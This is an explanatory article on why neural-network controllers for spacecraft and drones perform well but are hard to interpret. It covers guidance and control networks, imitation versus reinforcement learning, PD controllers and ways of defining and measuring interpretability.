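# The trade-off between performance and interpretability in deep learning for safety-critical control

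## How a neural network comes to steer a spacecraft or aircraft

The trade-off between performance and interpretability is the idea that the machine-learning models that perform a task best tend to be those people understand least. Deep neural networks are the usual example. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets during training. It is deep if it has several layers of arithmetic between input and output. Over the past decade, engineers have trained such networks as controllers for spacecraft and drones. A controller is the rule that turns the measured state of a craft into commands to its engines, wheels or rotors.

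Much of the work on spacecraft concerns the guidance and control network (G&CNet), a design developed at the European Space Agency. In *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Trends in Spacecraft Guidance Dynamics and Control*, Izzo, Märtens and Pan (2018) counted it among the most promising uses of deep learning in their field. Dario Izzo helped create the design, and his group and its partners produced much of the evidence on it. These controllers can fly very well, but nobody can tell from the weights why a network gave a particular command. How much that matters depends on what the network replaces and where its weights come from.

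### The control loop

An automatic pilot works in a loop. Sensors measure some quantities directly, such as rates of turn, accelerations and the direction of the Sun. Navigation software combines these measurements into an estimate of the state, the numbers that determine what the craft will do next: position, velocity, orientation, rate of turn and remaining mass. Guidance works out the path to follow. Control compares the state with that path and computes a correction, which the actuators (thrusters, rotors, spinning wheels) apply. The craft moves, and the sensors measure again.

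InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite from two German universities, runs this control loop once a second (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*). A gyroscope measures how fast the satellite turns, and a software module adds up those rates to estimate its orientation. The controller compares the result with the commanded orientation and calculates a torque for each of three reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up, the body of the satellite turns the other way. The standard controller is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which commands a correction proportional to the pointing error and to the rate of turn. It has two hand-tuned gains and a scale factor for the axis about which the satellite turns most easily, and an engineer can say what each does. For a series of manoeuvres in orbit, Djebko and colleagues replaced this controller with a neural network.

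Control is safety-critical when its failure can kill people or destroy the craft. The owner of an uncrewed craft can insure it and perhaps build another, although a falling drone can also hurt bystanders. Neither money nor a second attempt can make up for the loss of a crew. When a probe misses its comet, nobody dies, and engineers tend to call the failure mission-critical rather than safety-critical. But the comet may not return within a working lifetime, and the years of cruise are lost, so control of an unrepeatable mission also counts as safety-critical here.

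Poor performance can itself cause the loss of a spacecraft. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues point out in *Optimality principles in spacecraft neural guidance and control* (2024) that a spacecraft has no safe place to retreat to, and that a wasteful plan can fail the mission even when planners have built in margins. Because safety depends partly on performance, engineers are reluctant to give up performance for a controller that is easier to interpret.

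### The best command for every state

An optimal controller needs a stated goal. Engineers state it as a cost function, a quantity such as time or propellant that the controller should make as small as possible. The cost is usually a running total over the manoeuvre:

J = ∫ ℓ(x, u) dt

Here x is the state, u is the command, and ℓ is the cost per second of giving that command in that state. J is the flight time if ℓ = 1, or the propellant spent if ℓ is the rate of propellant flow. The optimal feedback, u*(x), is the function that gives the best command for every state, under a given model of the craft and cost function.

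One case is simple enough to solve by hand. A craft sits at rest 100 m from its target, and its engine can accelerate it at up to 1 m/s² directly towards or away from the target. To reach the target and stop there in the shortest possible time, the craft should thrust towards it at full power for 10 s and then brake at full power for 10 s. It covers 50 m in the first 10 s, reaching a speed of 10 m/s, and covers the other 50 m while braking.

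No other plan is faster. After t seconds the craft can be moving at no more than t m/s, and with s seconds left it can be moving at no more than s m/s if it is to stop in time. On a graph of speed against time, the curve for a trip of T seconds must therefore fit under a triangle with base T and height T/2. The area under the curve is the distance covered, so the craft can travel at most T²/4 metres. Setting T²/4 = 100 gives a minimum time of 20 seconds.

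This is a plan for a single starting point. The optimal feedback covers all of them. Let x now stand for position alone, measured from the target, and v for velocity, so that the craft starts at x = −100 and v = 0. At speed v the craft needs v²/2 metres to stop. If it approaches from the left, it should begin to brake at the moment when the distance left equals the stopping distance, which is when x = −v²/2. If it approaches from the right, v is negative and the same moment comes at x = v²/2. A single formula, x = −v|v|/2, describes both halves of this curve. To the left of the curve the craft should thrust forwards at full power, and to the right of it backwards. The whole optimal rule is then

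u = −sign(x + v|v|/2)

where sign gives +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. (Exactly on the curve the bracket is zero, and the convention is to brake, or to switch off if the craft is already at rest on the target.) At the start the bracket is −100, so u = +1. Ten seconds later it is −50 + 50 = 0, and the braking begins.

The rule also handles unplanned disturbances. Suppose something slows the craft from 5 m/s to 3 m/s five seconds into the flight. A craft following the timed plan would still start braking at 10 s and would stop 28 m short of the target. A craft following the feedback rule thrusts for another 6.6 s, brakes for 9.6 s, and stops on the target 21.2 s after the start, which is the shortest time still possible.

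This controller is optimal for its task and can be understood with school physics, so optimal performance does not by definition exclude a readable rule. Spacecraft tasks rarely have such a simple optimal rule. Izzo and colleagues explain in their 2024 review that, according to Richard Bellman's theory of dynamic programming, an optimal feedback exists outside some exceptional cases, even for tasks with random disturbances. The current state and the cost function are then enough to determine the best command, but the theory does not provide a formula for it. A probe with a low-thrust engine has a state of seven numbers (three for position, three for velocity, one for mass), compared with two in the example. Gravity also bends its path, and the optimal feedback has an irregular shape with sudden jumps.

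### Three ways to get the optimum on board

On most missions to date, specialists compute an optimal trajectory on the ground, well before launch, and upload it to the craft. An onboard controller then tracks the trajectory by correcting any deviations. This method has a long record of success, and it gives people a plan they can inspect, debate and simulate before the craft flies it.

Tracking a planned path works poorly when a deviation makes the plan obsolete. In the 100 m example, suppose a disturbance speeds the craft up from 5 m/s to 7 m/s at the five-second mark. A tracking controller would slow it down to rejoin the planned path, and it would arrive at 20 s. The optimal feedback would keep thrusting and arrive at 19.2 s. Falling behind is worse for the tracker, because the plan already uses full thrust and the craft can't catch up. Planners avoid this by holding some thrust in reserve,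 which makes the trip take longer or use more propellant. After a large enough deviation, ground controllers have to send a new plan.

Model predictive control moves the planning on board. At every step of the loop, a computer takes the current state and solves an optimisation problem to obtain a sequence of commands for the coming stretch of flight. It applies the first command, discards the rest, measures the new state and solves again. In the 100 m example, the computer would work out a new schedule of thrusting and braking every second or so and use only the start of it. The method reacts to deviations as the optimal feedback would, and the discarded part of each sequence is still useful because it shows where the computer predicts the craft will go. According to Izzo and colleagues, the modest computers that spacecraft carry and numerical solvers that do not always find an answer have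 limited the method's use in space.

A G&CNet needs neither the uploaded trajectory nor the solver on board. The hard computation happens on the ground, before the flight, and its result is a network that approximates u*(x) directly. Izzo, Meoni and colleagues (2022), in *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications*, describe the arrangement as a single network that takes the state from the navigation system and sends commands straight to the actuators. In symbols,

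u*(x) = N(x) + ε

where N is the network and ε is the error that training should make small. If a predictive controller and a G&CNet both reproduced the optimal feedback without error, and took equally long over it, they would be equivalent. In practice the predictive controller pays in computing time on board, and the G&CNet pays in approximation error and in the work of training. There is a further difference that bears on interpretability. A G&CNet outputs the next command and nothing else. To see where it is taking the craft, somebody has to simulate the flight forward.

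### What the network computes

Typical G&CNets are small. Those that Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, trained for a minimum-time transfer have six inputs (position and velocity in three dimensions), three hidden layers of 32 units, or neurons, and three outputs that give the direction of thrust. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the six inputs by six weights, adds up the products, adds one more number (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The 32 results become the inputs of the next layer. Written for a whole layer at once, the operation is

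L(i+1) = σ( W(i) L(i) + b(i) )

with L(i) for the numbers that enter layer i, W(i) for its table of weights, b(i) for its biases and σ for the activation function. The activation function is what makes the layers worthwhile. Without it, three layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, and a weighted sum cannot represent a sudden change from thrusting to braking.

The first layer of this network has 224 weights and biases, the next two have 1,056 each, and the output layer has 99, for a total of 2,435, few enough to print on a few pages. Under the universal approximation theorem, a network of this general kind can in principle make the error ε arbitrarily small, but the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the weights.

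One pass through the network, called an inference, takes about 2,300 multiplications, a similar number of additions and 96 evaluations of the activation function, whatever the state. An optimisation solver instead starts from a guess, simulates the flight, measures the error, corrects the guess and repeats, and the number of rounds it will need can't be guaranteed in advance. For a transfer from Earth to Venus, Izzo and Öztürk (2020), in *Real-Time Optimal Guidance and Control for Interplanetary Transfers Using Deep Networks*, report solution times of the order of minutes on a server processor, provided that the first guess was good enough for the solver to converge.

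The gap on a real craft would be narrower than these figures suggest, though still wide, because a predictive controller can start from its previous solution and work on a simplified problem. Izzo and colleagues report in the 2024 review that a network with three layers of 120 neurons ran 450 times a second on a small Parrot drone's processor, which is similar to one that has flown on an ESA satellite.

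### Training on solved examples

Imitation learning, which many of the papers call behavioural cloning, trains a network to reproduce example decisions. Here, an optimal control solver generates the examples. Each example pairs a state with the best command in that state, and the network needs a very large number of them.

Collecting optimal examples by solving the problem separately from thousands of starting points is slow, because each solution takes minutes. Izzo and Öztürk estimate that a million trajectories would take a single processor thread years. They devised a faster method, the backward generation of optimal examples, and used it to produce a million trajectories in about six hours.

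The 100 m example shows why the shortcut works. The calculation starts with the craft at rest at the target and runs backwards in time. Undoing six seconds of full braking puts the craft 18 m short of the target, moving at 6 m/s. Undoing two seconds of full thrust before that puts it 28 m short, moving at 4 m/s. The best command in this second state must be full thrust, followed two seconds later by braking. We know this without solving an optimization problem, because the state came from a path that is optimal by construction. Varying the two durations and mirroring each path gives every other state together with its correct command.

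For a spacecraft the procedure runs as follows.

1. Izzo and Öztürk first solve one problem in the ordinary way, to get a nominal trajectory. Their spacecraft has a mass of 1,500 kg and a thrust of 0.33 N, and it reaches the orbit of Venus after 1.376 years at a cost of 210 kg of propellant. The solution rests on Lev Pontryagin's minimum principle, which attaches to every component of the state a second number, its costate. The costate measures how much the remaining cost would change if that component changed slightly. Once the state and the costates are known, an explicit formula gives the best thrust. The difficulty lies in finding starting costates that lead to the target, and a direct attempt on the minimum-propellant problem fails almost every time. They therefore begin with a smoothed version of the cost function and remove the smoothing in small steps.

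2. They take the state and costates at the moment of arrival and alter them slightly at random, within limits that keep Pontryagin's conditions satisfied. One small equation then fixes the point on Venus's orbit at which the new trajectory arrives.

3. From there they integrate the equations of motion backwards in time. The result is another trajectory that meets the conditions for an optimum, at the cost of one simulation.

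4. They sample each trajectory at 100 points or so and store each state with its best command. Their largest database holds almost 100 million such pairs.

5. Training adjusts the weights, a few thousand examples at a time, to reduce the average mismatch between the network's commands and the stored ones. For the policy network, the version that outputs thrust directly, the mismatch is the squared error in throttle plus a term that grows with the angle between the two thrust directions. A fifth of the data stays out of the training for checking.

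6. The last step is to let the network fly the simulated spacecraft. This matters more than the average mismatch, because in flight each command changes the state from which the next one follows. The trained networks could bring the craft to the target orbit with about 2% more propellant than the mathematical optimum, on a nominal trajectory that the training data had excluded.

The method is limited by its training examples. It works only for problems that can be solved using Pontryagin's conditions. Those conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a teacher trajectory can satisfy them and still be only locally optimal. A more common problem is that the examples don't cover every state the craft may reach. Small network errors or a disturbance can push the craft into states unlike any in the database, where training has not constrained the network's commands, and the errors can then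 compound until the flight becomes unstable. One remedy is to fly the trained network in simulation, collect the states into which it strays, use the solver to compute the right commands for them, and train again. Izzo and colleagues note the criticism that every extra example requires more solver time.

### Training by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the network learns without a teacher by flying a simulated craft. A reward function scores each flight, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that commands that led to high scores become more likely. Early in training, the commands are close to random. Holt and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which picks each command at random from a spread centred on the network's output and limits how far one update can shift the controller. The spread narrows as the scores improve. In the actual flight, the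 controller uses only the central value.

Much of the work goes into designing the reward. Holt and colleagues report that when the reward simply penalised the final errors in position and velocity, training tended to settle on flights that matched the target's velocity while still far from the target. They fixed this by making the velocity tolerance looser the further away the craft ended up, so that closing the distance came first. A transfer lasting years is also scored only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which commands contributed to the score, so they spread the part of the reward that concerns time or propellant over the steps of the flight. Drone racing has less of this problem because every metre gained towards the next gate can be rewarded separately.

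Engineers can also vary the simulator between training flights to prepare the controller for a craft that differs from the model. For InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's assumed moments of inertia by up to 15% about each axis during training. They could not measure these exactly in orbit, but a controller that worked across the whole range had a fair chance of working on the real satellite without further training.

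Holt and colleagues used imitation learning and reinforcement learning to train networks of the same size on four simulated tasks. The first task, taken from a trajectory-design competition, was a minimum-time transfer lasting about four and a half years. The imitation network arrived 5.0 days later than the optimum, and the reinforcement network arrived 14.8 days later than the optimum. Reinforcement learning needed 634 million training samples on this task, compared with 40 million for imitation learning, but it needed fewer than imitation learning on the other three. The researchers then disturbed the flights in four ways, running 200 simulations for each. The table gives the percentage of flights that reached the target within tolerance in both position and velocity, with imitation learning first and reinforcement learning second.

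| Task | Wrong starting state | Missed thrust | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition transfer | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 93 | 98 / 100 | 84.5 / 98.5 |
| Earth to Mars | 4 / 100 | 2.5 / 93.5 | 7.5 / 100 | 0.5 / 87 |
| Landing on asteroid Psyche | 22 / 100 | 64.5 / 92.5 | 82 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Landing on comet 67P | 100 / 100 | 19 / 96 | 0 / 74.5 | 100 / 100 |

Reinforcement learning performs much better overall, but the Mars row overstates its lead. The imitation network missed the velocity tolerance there even without disturbances, reaching Mars's neighbourhood at about 1,500 m/s relative to the target when the limit was 1,000 m/s. Its examples all assumed a single arrival date, and so a single position for Mars, while the reinforcement network was trained on many arrival dates. A better set of examples might close part of the gap, as Holt and colleagues suggest.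 The two landings also show how much the imitation network depends on its examples. On 67P it handled wrong starting states and thrust errors perfectly, but it failed every time navigation errors pushed the spacecraft outside the trajectories in the network's database.

In the comet landing problem, the solver that served as the teacher also missed a better path. Its solution went one and a half times round the comet, as seen from the rotating surface, and took 15.7 hours. Reinforcement learning found a path that went half way round in 11.6 hours and used slightly less propellant (0.035% less by the study's measure). A check with the solver confirmed that its original solution was only a local optimum. An imitation network could hardly have found the faster path, because nothing like it was in the training data.

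A drawback of reinforcement learning is that it makes the controller's objective less clear. An imitation network is trained to reproduce solutions that minimize a stated cost function, so an engineer who doubts a command can compute the optimal one with the solver and compare the two. A reward function combines arrival, speed, fuel and any other terms that helped training, and Izzo and colleagues object that it is often unclear which principle of optimality the resulting controller follows. Some drone-racing researchers consider this an advantage, because a reward can express what people want from an uncertain flight better than a classical cost function can. Izzo and colleagues agree for cases where uncertainty dominates. Many space missions, however, have well-measured craft and few disturbances, so the choice of method depends on the case. Holt and colleagues propose combining the two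 methods, using imitation to provide a good starting point and reinforcement learning to add robustness.

### The idea from the study of movement

The approach has a distant biological source. In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed, in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, that the nervous system controls movement by something like optimal feedback control. They wanted to explain the old puzzle of why people reach for a cup reliably but hardly ever with the same motion twice. If the brain stored a desired path and corrected every departure from it, the motions should be more alike than they are.

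Their answer was the minimal intervention principle, which *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002) presents as a property of optimal feedback for typical movement tasks. The controller corrects a deviation from the average path only when the deviation interferes with the goal. A hand reaching for a cup, for example, may vary its path in any way that does not affect whether it gets there. Correcting this harmless variation would take effort and, because muscle commands are noisy, would add errors. Todorov's later review, *Optimality principles in sensorimotor control*, places the principle in a wider shift in the field from theories about the best trajectory to theories about the best feedback rule.

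Izzo and colleagues accurately describe their approach as only loosely inspired by the theory of movement. They borrow its principle that a single function, derived from a goal, should link state to action. They use this principle to argue against tracking uploaded trajectories, which uses thrust to return the craft to a path that may no longer be worth following, as with the craft that a disturbance sped up to 7 m/s.

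A G&CNet is an ordinary layered network of the kind engineers also use to recognise images, and it learns from examples generated by a numerical solver. It does not borrow its wiring from biology, as networks modelled on a worm's nervous system do, and it does not signal in spikes as nerve cells do.

The principle of minimal intervention also changes between human movement and the control of a craft. Todorov and Jordan derived it from uncertainty, whereas most of the example trajectories for imitation learning assume a craft that moves exactly as the model predicts. A minimum-time controller also does not intervene minimally in any everyday sense. In the 100 m example, the engine runs at full power from start to finish. The function that the network approximates resembles human movement, but knowledge of the motor system does not help an engineer work out what any one of the network's 2,435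 numbers does.

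## What makes a controller interpretable

A controller is interpretable if its designers built it so that a competent person can follow how the inputs produce the command. For example, an engineer can work out why a PD controller gave a particular command from its formula and two gains, whereas the weights of a G&CNet are not enough to explain its commands.

Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or to present something in understandable terms to a human. That definition covers a rule people can read, but also an explanation someone gives of a rule they can't. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that papers used the word for several different ideas, often without defining it, and *Interpretable ML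 Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

### Reading the gains of a PD controller

Djebko and colleagues give the law by which InnoCube's standard controller computes the torque τ about the satellite's three axes:

τ = −k_p sign(q_s) q_v − k_d (1 + q_v·q_v) ω

Here ω is the rate of turn. The orientation error is a quaternion, four numbers that describe a rotation. If the satellite is off target by an angle θ about one axis, then q_s = cos(θ/2), and q_v is a vector of length sin(θ/2) along that axis. The sign factor makes the satellite turn the shorter way. The bracket equals 1 on target and 2 when the satellite faces the opposite way, so the controller resists rotation more strongly far from the target.

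For small errors sin(θ/2) is close to θ/2, and about a single axis the law becomes

τ = −(k_p/2) θ − k_d ω

which describes a spring with a damper. The published value of k_p, 3.99 × 10⁻³ N·m, sets the stiffness of the spring. An error of 1° about the x-axis produces a torque of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ N·m back towards the target. At 60° from the target and at rest, the full law commands 2 × 10⁻³ N·m, which is the most a wheel can deliver, so a larger k_p would gain nothing beyond that angle.

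The damping gain k_d is 1.49 × 10⁻² N·m·s. With the satellite's moment of inertia about the x-axis, 0.0428 kg·m², the two gains give a damping ratio of 0.81. The satellite should overshoot its target by about 1.4% of the initial error and settle with a time constant of about 6 seconds. Doubling k_p alone would raise the overshoot to about 11%. These figures ignore the control loop's one-second step and the limits of the wheels, but they let an engineer roughly predict the effect of changing a gain.

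Both gains are multiplied by 0.2 for the z-axis, where the moment of inertia is less than a quarter as large. This keeps the response similar about all axes, but it may also leave small errors uncorrected. A 1° error about the z-axis produces a command of only 7 × 10⁻⁶ N·m. In the team's simulator, the smallest torque the wheels could deliver was 10⁻⁵ N·m, a figure the team later corrected to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the real wheels don't respond to smaller commands, the controller can't correct an error about this axis until it reaches 1.4°, or 2.2° with the corrected figure. In orbit, the PD controller's largest pointing errors were about the z-axis, commonly between 1° and 2°. Djebko and colleagues don't connect these errors to the low gains, and they also recorded wheels that failed to respond near zero speed, which could have a similar effect. Still, an engineer can see from the gains a possible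 cause to check and a number to change.

### Lipton's three senses

Lipton distinguishes three ways people can understand a model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it, for example because they can prove that training always reaches the same solution.

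He also notes that simulatability can mean being able to work out one output or being able to take in the whole model, and the first may take far less effort. The meaning of algorithmic transparency has since changed, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to the procedure that turns an input into an output. This suits controllers better because many of them involve no learning. The table applies these ideas to five controllers and gives both readings of algorithmic transparency in the last column.

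| Controller | One command by hand | The whole at once | Each part | The method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model predictive control | No | No | The problem, but not the solver's steps | Depends on the problem |
| Lookup table, a million entries | Yes | No | Yes, but without reasons | Depends on who filled it |
| Decision tree, 10,000 leaves | Yes | No | Yes, if the inputs have a meaning | Yes |
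| Network of three neurons | Yes | Yes | Only after some algebra | Partly |

With model predictive control, an engineer can read the cost function, the model of the craft and the thrust limits line by line. The solver may take thousands of steps to turn these into a command, and following them by hand would teach an engineer little. But an engineer who wonders why the craft did not brake earlier can write a plan that does, simulate it once and compare the costs. Whether the method deserves trust depends on the problem. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that its cost has a single valley, mathematicians can prove that a suitable solver finds the best plan. The comet landing problem was not convex, and the solver settled on the slower path.

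A lookup table needs no solver, and each entry is easy to read because it gives the command for one state, such as thrust in a particular direction. The whole table is harder to understand. If an engineer divides each of six state variables into ten steps, the table has a million entries. Finding one takes seconds with an index, but reading them all at one per second would take more than eleven days and wouldn't explain why any command was chosen. A table filled from a neural network is as opaque as the network, whereas one filled by dynamic programming at least has entries chosen to minimize a stated cost function.

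In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the closing speed exceeds 0.5 m/s, leads to a leaf that holds a command. A balanced tree with ten thousand leaves needs at most 14 questions to reach a command, and an engineer can see which answer would have led to a different leaf. But the whole tree contains 9,999 questions. This is why Lipton argues that a deep tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

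Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a controller that is about as compact as a network can be. It drives a simulated car that sits in a valley and has too weak an engine to climb the right-hand hill without first rocking back and forth. From the position x and the velocity v, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

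left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

This amounts to three neurons with no hidden layer. Anyone can work out a command in a minute, but the nine numbers are misleading when read one at a time, because only differences between the scores matter. At the bottom of the valley, near x = −0.5, the controller coasts only if v exceeds about 0.067, and speeds in this task never exceed 0.07. The velocity weights alone would suggest that a car moving right usually coasts, since coasting has the largest positive one, but it also has the lowest constant, −0.630. Subtracting the left score from the right one shows that pushing right scores higher than pushing left when v > 0.044x + 0.013. On the right-hand slope, the controller therefore keeps climbing if the car is fast enough and otherwise goes back for another run-up.

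The example also casts doubt on a ranking in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), under which every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This controller is simulatable, but its weights mean little on their own. Its training is only partly transparent, because Kohler and colleagues fitted such controllers with a simple statistical method whose behaviour is well understood, but used examples from a deep network.

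### What interpretability is not

Open code and data do not make a controller interpretable. InnoCube stores its neural controller in a file of about 105 kB that contains the architecture and all of the roughly 11,000 weights and biases, for a network with 39 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Anybody with the file can compute the command for any state, and the team has also published telemetry from its manoeuvres. But the surrounding software treats the network as an "input-output black box", and the engineers must do the same, because they know every number but cannot say what any of them is for. Conversely, if a manufacturer kept the gains of a PD controller secret, the controller would be interpretable to its own engineers but hidden from everyone else.

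The 2019 survey, as restated in *NEWRON* (2021), treats interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as what people actively do to reveal how it works. In post-hoc explanation, a separate method explains an opaque model's decision after the model has made it. Engineers can then keep whatever performance the opaque model offers, but the explanation may be plausible but wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on explanations from human players, gave reasons for them. Nothing ensured that those reasons were related to the choices. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues for building interpretable models instead.

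Predictability is a separate property. A pilot can often predict what a colleague will do, even though the colleague's brain is not interpretable in any of Lipton's senses. The output of a readable rule can also be hard to predict. The formula for the 100 m flight fits on one line, but near the curve where braking begins, a one-centimetre error in the measured position can change the command from full thrust to full braking.

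Engineers can prove that a controller has a property without understanding how the controller works. During the neural network's flights, InnoCube's software clipped torque commands to a fixed limit, so an engineer could be sure that no command would exceed it, whatever the network computed. Engineers use formal verification to seek similar certainty about more complicated properties.

### Who is asking, and how much time they have

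Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the need for explanation depends on the user's expertise, the time available and whether the question concerns one decision or the system's general behaviour. These are hypotheses they propose testing, but all three factors matter on a satellite. A control engineer sees a spring and a damper in the PD law, where most people would see only symbols. Djebko and colleagues ran their first tests during radio contacts of at most about 12 minutes. During such a contact, an operator has to decide quickly whether to leave the controller on, while an investigator can spend weeks on the same data.

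How interpretable a controller is depends as much on the question being asked as on who is reading it. With a decision tree of ten thousand leaves, a reader can find out within a minute why a thruster fired at a certain moment, but reading the same tree is nearly useless for determining whether the satellite could ever spin faster than 20° per second.

Some systems may not need an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, since people can reasonably trust a system once they have studied the problem well and validated the solution in real use. They think interpretability is needed when nobody can write down everything the system should do or avoid. By this criterion, a new neural controller needs to be interpretable, because it has no long service record and its designers cannot list every situation in which it might fail.

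### Measuring it

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by how closely they match real use. In an application-grounded test, real users do their real task, such as engineers diagnosing a fault in a spacecraft. A human-grounded test simplifies the task so that volunteers can do it. A functionally grounded test uses a numerical proxy for interpretability instead of people, and is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy.

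Tree depth is a popular measure of interpretability, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits it to keep trees simulatable. Depth measures the effort needed to work out one command but not the size of the tree, since a tree 14 questions deep can have anywhere from 15 to 16,384 leaves. Counting rules or nodes does measure size, but Kohler and colleagues object that a person follows only one path through a tree to reach a command. Counting the terms in a formula does not measure how difficult each term is. The PD law for InnoCube has two terms, but computing the quaternion inside them can take 16 multiplications. None of these counts measures whether the inputs mean anything to the reader.

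Kohler and colleagues propose measuring a controller's interpretability by how long a computer takes to produce one command and how many bytes the controller's program occupies. They first rewrite every controller as a plain sequence of operations, because otherwise controllers of the same type got almost the same score even when one had far more parameters than another. After this rewriting, the measures led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. But running time is still an indirect guide to how well a person understands a controller, and it would not have exposed the misleading weight in the mountain-car controller.

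The alternative is to test whether people can simulate the model. In forward simulation, they predict the output from the model and an input. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change for the output to be different. An engineer can do both with the PD law. For example, if InnoCube is 2° off target about the x-axis, the engineer can work out that the torque would be zero if the satellite were already turning back at 0.27° per second.

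*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a forward test that timed 15 people as they traced controllers for balancing a pole on a cart through five states each. The controllers were a decision tree, a list of rules and a small network. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) compares a tree, a written paragraph and a network for motorway driving on accuracy, time and participants' ratings. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that there is no standard procedure for such tests. Its survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and asked how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

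People can pass a simulation test and still miss a serious mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

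The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. They did better in the third experiment, where everyone made an estimate before seeing the model. In the fourth, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the odd apartments. Too much information seems to have distracted people from the unusual case.

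The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and trained engineers reading two gains might do much better. But the participants who reviewed a formula knew how the model worked and still failed to catch its worst error, which is the most serious failure in a safety review. A more relevant test for a satellite would be to hide a fault in the controller, such as a reversed sign on one gain, and measure whether the engineers find it before the next radio contact.

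## Why a network that acts optimally resists explanation

A G&CNet is small and its goal is simple, but an engineer who has its weights and knows its goal still can't say why it began to brake when it did. Part of the difficulty is that the optimal feedback would be hard to describe even if it were stored in some other form. Training adds to the difficulty because the network is trained on the solver's answers but not on the reasons for them. Many commands also make sense only because of what they allow the spacecraft to do weeks or months later.

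### Sudden jumps in the best command

Suppose the craft in the 100 m example is heading for its target at 10 m/s, so it needs 50 m to stop. At that speed, the best command is full thrust with 100 m or 51 m left, but full braking with 49 m left. An engineer therefore can't assume that similar states get similar commands, as people usually do when trying to understand an unfamiliar machine.

The boundary between thrusting and braking has a short formula in that example, but Izzo and colleagues show a more complicated boundary in a problem that also has only two state variables. A wobbling satellite must use its thrusters to return to a clean spin about its axis of symmetry in the shortest possible time. The state variables are its rates of turn about the other two axes. Although this is one of the rare spacecraft problems with an exact solution, the line at which the thrusters reverse is complex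 and discontinuous.

A textbook version with a single pair of thrusters shows how such shapes arise. Without torque, the wobble moves the two rates of turn around a circle at a steady pace. A constant torque shifts the centre of the circle by a fixed distance c, to one side or the other. Pontryagin's principle then requires the torque to reverse after every half-turn, and each half-turn can shrink the wobble by at most 2c. A wobble ten times as large as c therefore takes about five half-turns to remove. The points where the torque reverses form a chain of equal semicircles.

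The rule "reverse the torque every half-turn" is easy to understand. But a feedback controller has to compute the command from the current state, and in terms of the state, the boundary where the torque reverses is a chain of semicircles. For a probe with seven state variables, the boundary is a six-dimensional surface that nobody can draw.

The choice of cost function affects how rough the optimal feedback is, and rougher feedback is harder to describe and to learn. Izzo and colleagues show that in simulated drone landings, minimising energy produces smoother commands than minimising time, and networks reproduce the smoother commands more accurately. Minimising time can require a jump from full thrust to full braking. A network with a continuous activation function is itself continuous, so it has to pass through every value in between, and somewhere near the switch its command is wrong by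 at least half the size of the jump. Extra neurons can narrow the region where the commands are wrong but can't remove it.

### Answers without the derivation

The solver that generates the training examples does have a reason for each command. In the Earth–Venus problem of Izzo and Öztürk, it decides whether to run the engine by computing a switching function:

S = 1 − (c₁/m) |Bᵀλ| − c₂ λₘ

The 1 is the amount that running the engine at full throttle for one unit of time adds to the quantity being minimized. The next term is how much the push would reduce that quantity over the rest of the flight. It depends on the maximum thrust c₁, the mass m, the costates λ of the orbit, and a matrix B that converts a push into a change of orbit. The last term accounts for the craft becoming lighter, where c₂ is the rate at which it burns propellant and λₘ is the costate of mass. The engine runs at full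 throttle when S is negative, because the last two terms then outweigh the 1, and stays off when S is positive.

This explains a command well, and an engineer could calculate each term. But a network that learns the policy directly is trained only on states and the resulting commands, without the costates that made the rule simple. It has to reproduce the same boundary from the state alone, and the boundary is intricate when expressed in terms of the state.

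Most weights in a G&CNet contribute to most commands, unlike the entries of a lookup table, so an engineer who retrains the network to correct one command may change others far away. The position of a weight also has no meaning, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves every command unchanged. A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons can therefore be written in about (32!)³, or 10¹⁰⁶, ways that all produce the same commands.

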